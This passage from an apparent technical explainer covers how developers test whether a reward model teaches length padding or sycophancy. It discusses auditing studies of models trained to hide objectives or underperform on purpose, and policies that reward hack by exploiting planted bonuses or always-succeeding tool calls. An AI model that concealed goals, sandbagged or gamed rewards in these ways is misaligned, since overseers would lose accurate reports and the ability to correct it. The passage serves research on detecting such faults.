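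If removing only the reward for length lowers sycophancy as much as removing the rewards for both length and sycophancy, the rise in sycophancy mostly came with length. If sycophancy stays high when both rewards are removed, something else in the reward or the training is responsible. If it falls only when its own reward is removed, the developer can conclude that this reward drove it, for this policy and these training settings. Lamparth and colleagues consider sycophancy and stated confidence the features most likely to shift when a developer corrects for length, so the developer should also measure confidence in each run.

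| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Did both faults grow in training? | Answers to the same prompts before and after, from graders whom length doesn't sway |
| Does the reward pay for length? | Short and long answers, equally candid and equally correct |
| Does it pay for sycophancy? | Sycophantic and candid answers, equally long and equally wrong |
| Does it pay for the combination? | All four versions, with up to 16 times as many pairs |
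| Did labellers want this? | Their choices on the same pairs, some repeated |
| Which labels taught it? | Influence scores, then a human check of the flagged labels |
| Does the payment drive the behaviour? | Training runs with each payment removed |
| Is an unlisted fault involved? | An open search for features, then edited pairs for each candidate |

An open search may miss a real signal. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for surface features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses. On RewardBench 2, it recovered a known association with length, even though the search was not aimed at length. In the part of the benchmark about following precise instructions, it retained none of its 95 candidate features. This could mean either that there was no such signal or that the features could not express it.

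### Planting a fault and looking for it

When a method finds no fault, one way to interpret the result is to plant a fault of the suspected kind and see whether the method finds it. Researchers train a model to have a particular fault, hide the fault from investigators and count how often the investigators identify it. They call such models *model organisms*, after the laboratory animals that stand in for people in medical research.

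In the best-known auditing exercise, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to exploit a list of reward-model biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the list had 52 biases and that some teams spent tens of researcher-hours on the work. The exercise shows that people can discover that a model is pursuing reward-model biases in general. However, four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and finding the general objective is easier than working out how strongly a reward signal favours each bias.

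In another 2025 game, described by Kocher and colleagues, an auditing team examined three normal models and two that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The team classified only one of the five correctly. A test needs normal models to measure how often a method reports a fault that a model doesn't have.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the game many times. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, trained the models not to confess, and gave the investigator different tools. The investigator could submit ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

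The behaviours included two kinds of sycophancy, constant flattery and deference to users who were wrong. Ordinary conversation reliably exposed the flattery but exposed the deference in only 17 of 64 runs. Summaries of longer test conversations raised this to 41. The investigator also mistook one fault for another, diagnosing sycophancy from summaries that plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation. A developer trying to separate two faults needs a test that counts this kind of error, which a test allowing ten guesses at a single fault hardly does.

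Kocher and colleagues come closer to testing a mixture. Their method compares a model's probabilities for each possible next word before and after fine-tuning, then groups words whose probabilities rose together. They applied it to a model trained on false facts about cake baking and code comments. One group consisted of baking terms and another mostly of coding terms, though it also included "Cake". A third group reflected the capitalised headings of the training documents, which nobody had meant to teach. On models with many planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. Unlike baking and programming, however, padding and sycophancy can use the same words.

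In separate experiments, Min and colleagues planted the two faults of the worked example by reversing labels in a set of 15,000 pairs to favour longer answers (6.56% of labels) or more sycophantic ones (4.17%). Influence scores detected the reversed labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. A trusted set of 50 pairs was enough, but using one from a different dataset lowered the AUC to 0.62. The developer will therefore probably miss more of the labels that taught sycophancy than of those that taught length.

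### Rewards with known parts

Another check starts from a reward whose parts are known because the researchers wrote them. In their eight setups, Wang, Hao and colleagues used

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the response shows the chosen fault, such as praising itself, and 0 otherwise. They recorded the two terms separately, so they could see when the policy began to collect the bonus at the expense of quality. They then tested whether detectors that saw only the total score and the responses could find that moment. Their own detector, an AI agent that compares responses from different stages of training, found it in all six runs where the policy exploited the bonus, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six. Each run had only one planted fault, and the researchers left combinations to future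 work.

Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, assembled a reward for a model that answers questions by chaining calls to software tools. It gives points for a valid format, for calls that match the tools' specifications, for calls that run without error, and for a correct final answer. They trained the same model with and without the two middle parts:

| Added to format and answer points | Overall accuracy | One-call tasks | Six-call tasks |
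|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.2% | 94.4% | 0% |
| Points for running | 63.6% | 87.3% | 0% |
| Points for matching the specification | 71.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Both | 98.6% | 99.4% | 90.0% |

Without the specification points, giving points for successful runs made the model worse. In the training logs, it sent most questions to a few tools that always ran, collecting those points while answering wrongly, even though the full reward gave five times as many points for a correct answer as for a successful run.

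These are the same four cells as in the test of length and sycophancy. The interaction is 98.6 − 71.3 − 63.6 + 66.2 = 29.9 points, far larger than the effect of either part alone. Someone who saw only the trained model might conclude that the reward favoured certain tools, but no part of the reward refers to any. The diagnosis therefore needs both scores and training runs. The ablation doesn't fully isolate the effect of each part, because Kulkarni and colleagues redistributed the weight of each removed part among the others.

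Researchers can also test a diagnostic method by removing parts of it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) removed parts of a set of automatic detectors that guide a language model in revising a reward. Removing the detector for reward hacking revealed that it had been raising false alarms on one task. In another control, the language model received the names of possible failures but not which ones had occurred, and this alone recovered much of the benefit. A developer can use the same control to check whether a real diagnosis leads to better corrections than a generic list of faults.

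### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this about their own models, citing *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which found that training on a single narrow topic leaves an obvious mark inside a model. Some planted faults are also simpler than those that arise naturally. For example, Ng and colleagues used a fixed sentence for sycophancy.

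How researchers plant a fault affects its detection as much as which fault they plant. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small language models by seven training methods, adjusting the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. The success of tools that read the models' internals still varied widely with the training method. The quirks were often hardest to find when worked into the model's original preference training, the most realistic of the seven methods and the closest to how a reward model acquires a bias. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest.

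Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. A tool that translates a model's internal states into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Crude training can damage a model so much that a useful tool appears to fail. A method's success rate on natural faults could therefore be higher or lower than its rate on planted ones.

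Natural faults are also more likely to resemble good behaviour. In experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, policies exploited a bonus sooner when it rewarded something that good answers already tended to contain. On one dataset, exploitation of a bonus for particular words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, took hold at step 116. Exploitation of a bonus for self-praise, which was less common in successful answers, took hold only at step 478. If this holds for natural faults, training will first amplify some of those that are hardest to separate.

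Evidence from natural faults is scarcer because nobody knows the true faults in advance. Min and colleagues' check of real labels is the most direct example here, since people reviewed what the method had flagged. *RewardExplainer* instead tested whether its suspected biases were useful for retraining three reward models. All three improved on two tests of bias and largely kept their general accuracy. This supports the suspicions as a group, but the retraining could have helped even if some were wrong.

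The developer could best rehearse the worked diagnosis by planting the suspected mixture in their own reward model. They would rewrite some of the original preference pairs to build five versions of the model. One would reward only length, one only sycophancy, one both independently, one only the combination of the two, and one neither. A colleague who doesn't know which is which would then run the whole diagnosis on all five. If the colleague can't tell them apart, the developer has little reason to trust the procedure on the real reward. If the colleague can, the procedure works for faults of that form and strength, and the developer can repeat the rehearsal with weaker faults to find out where it stops working.
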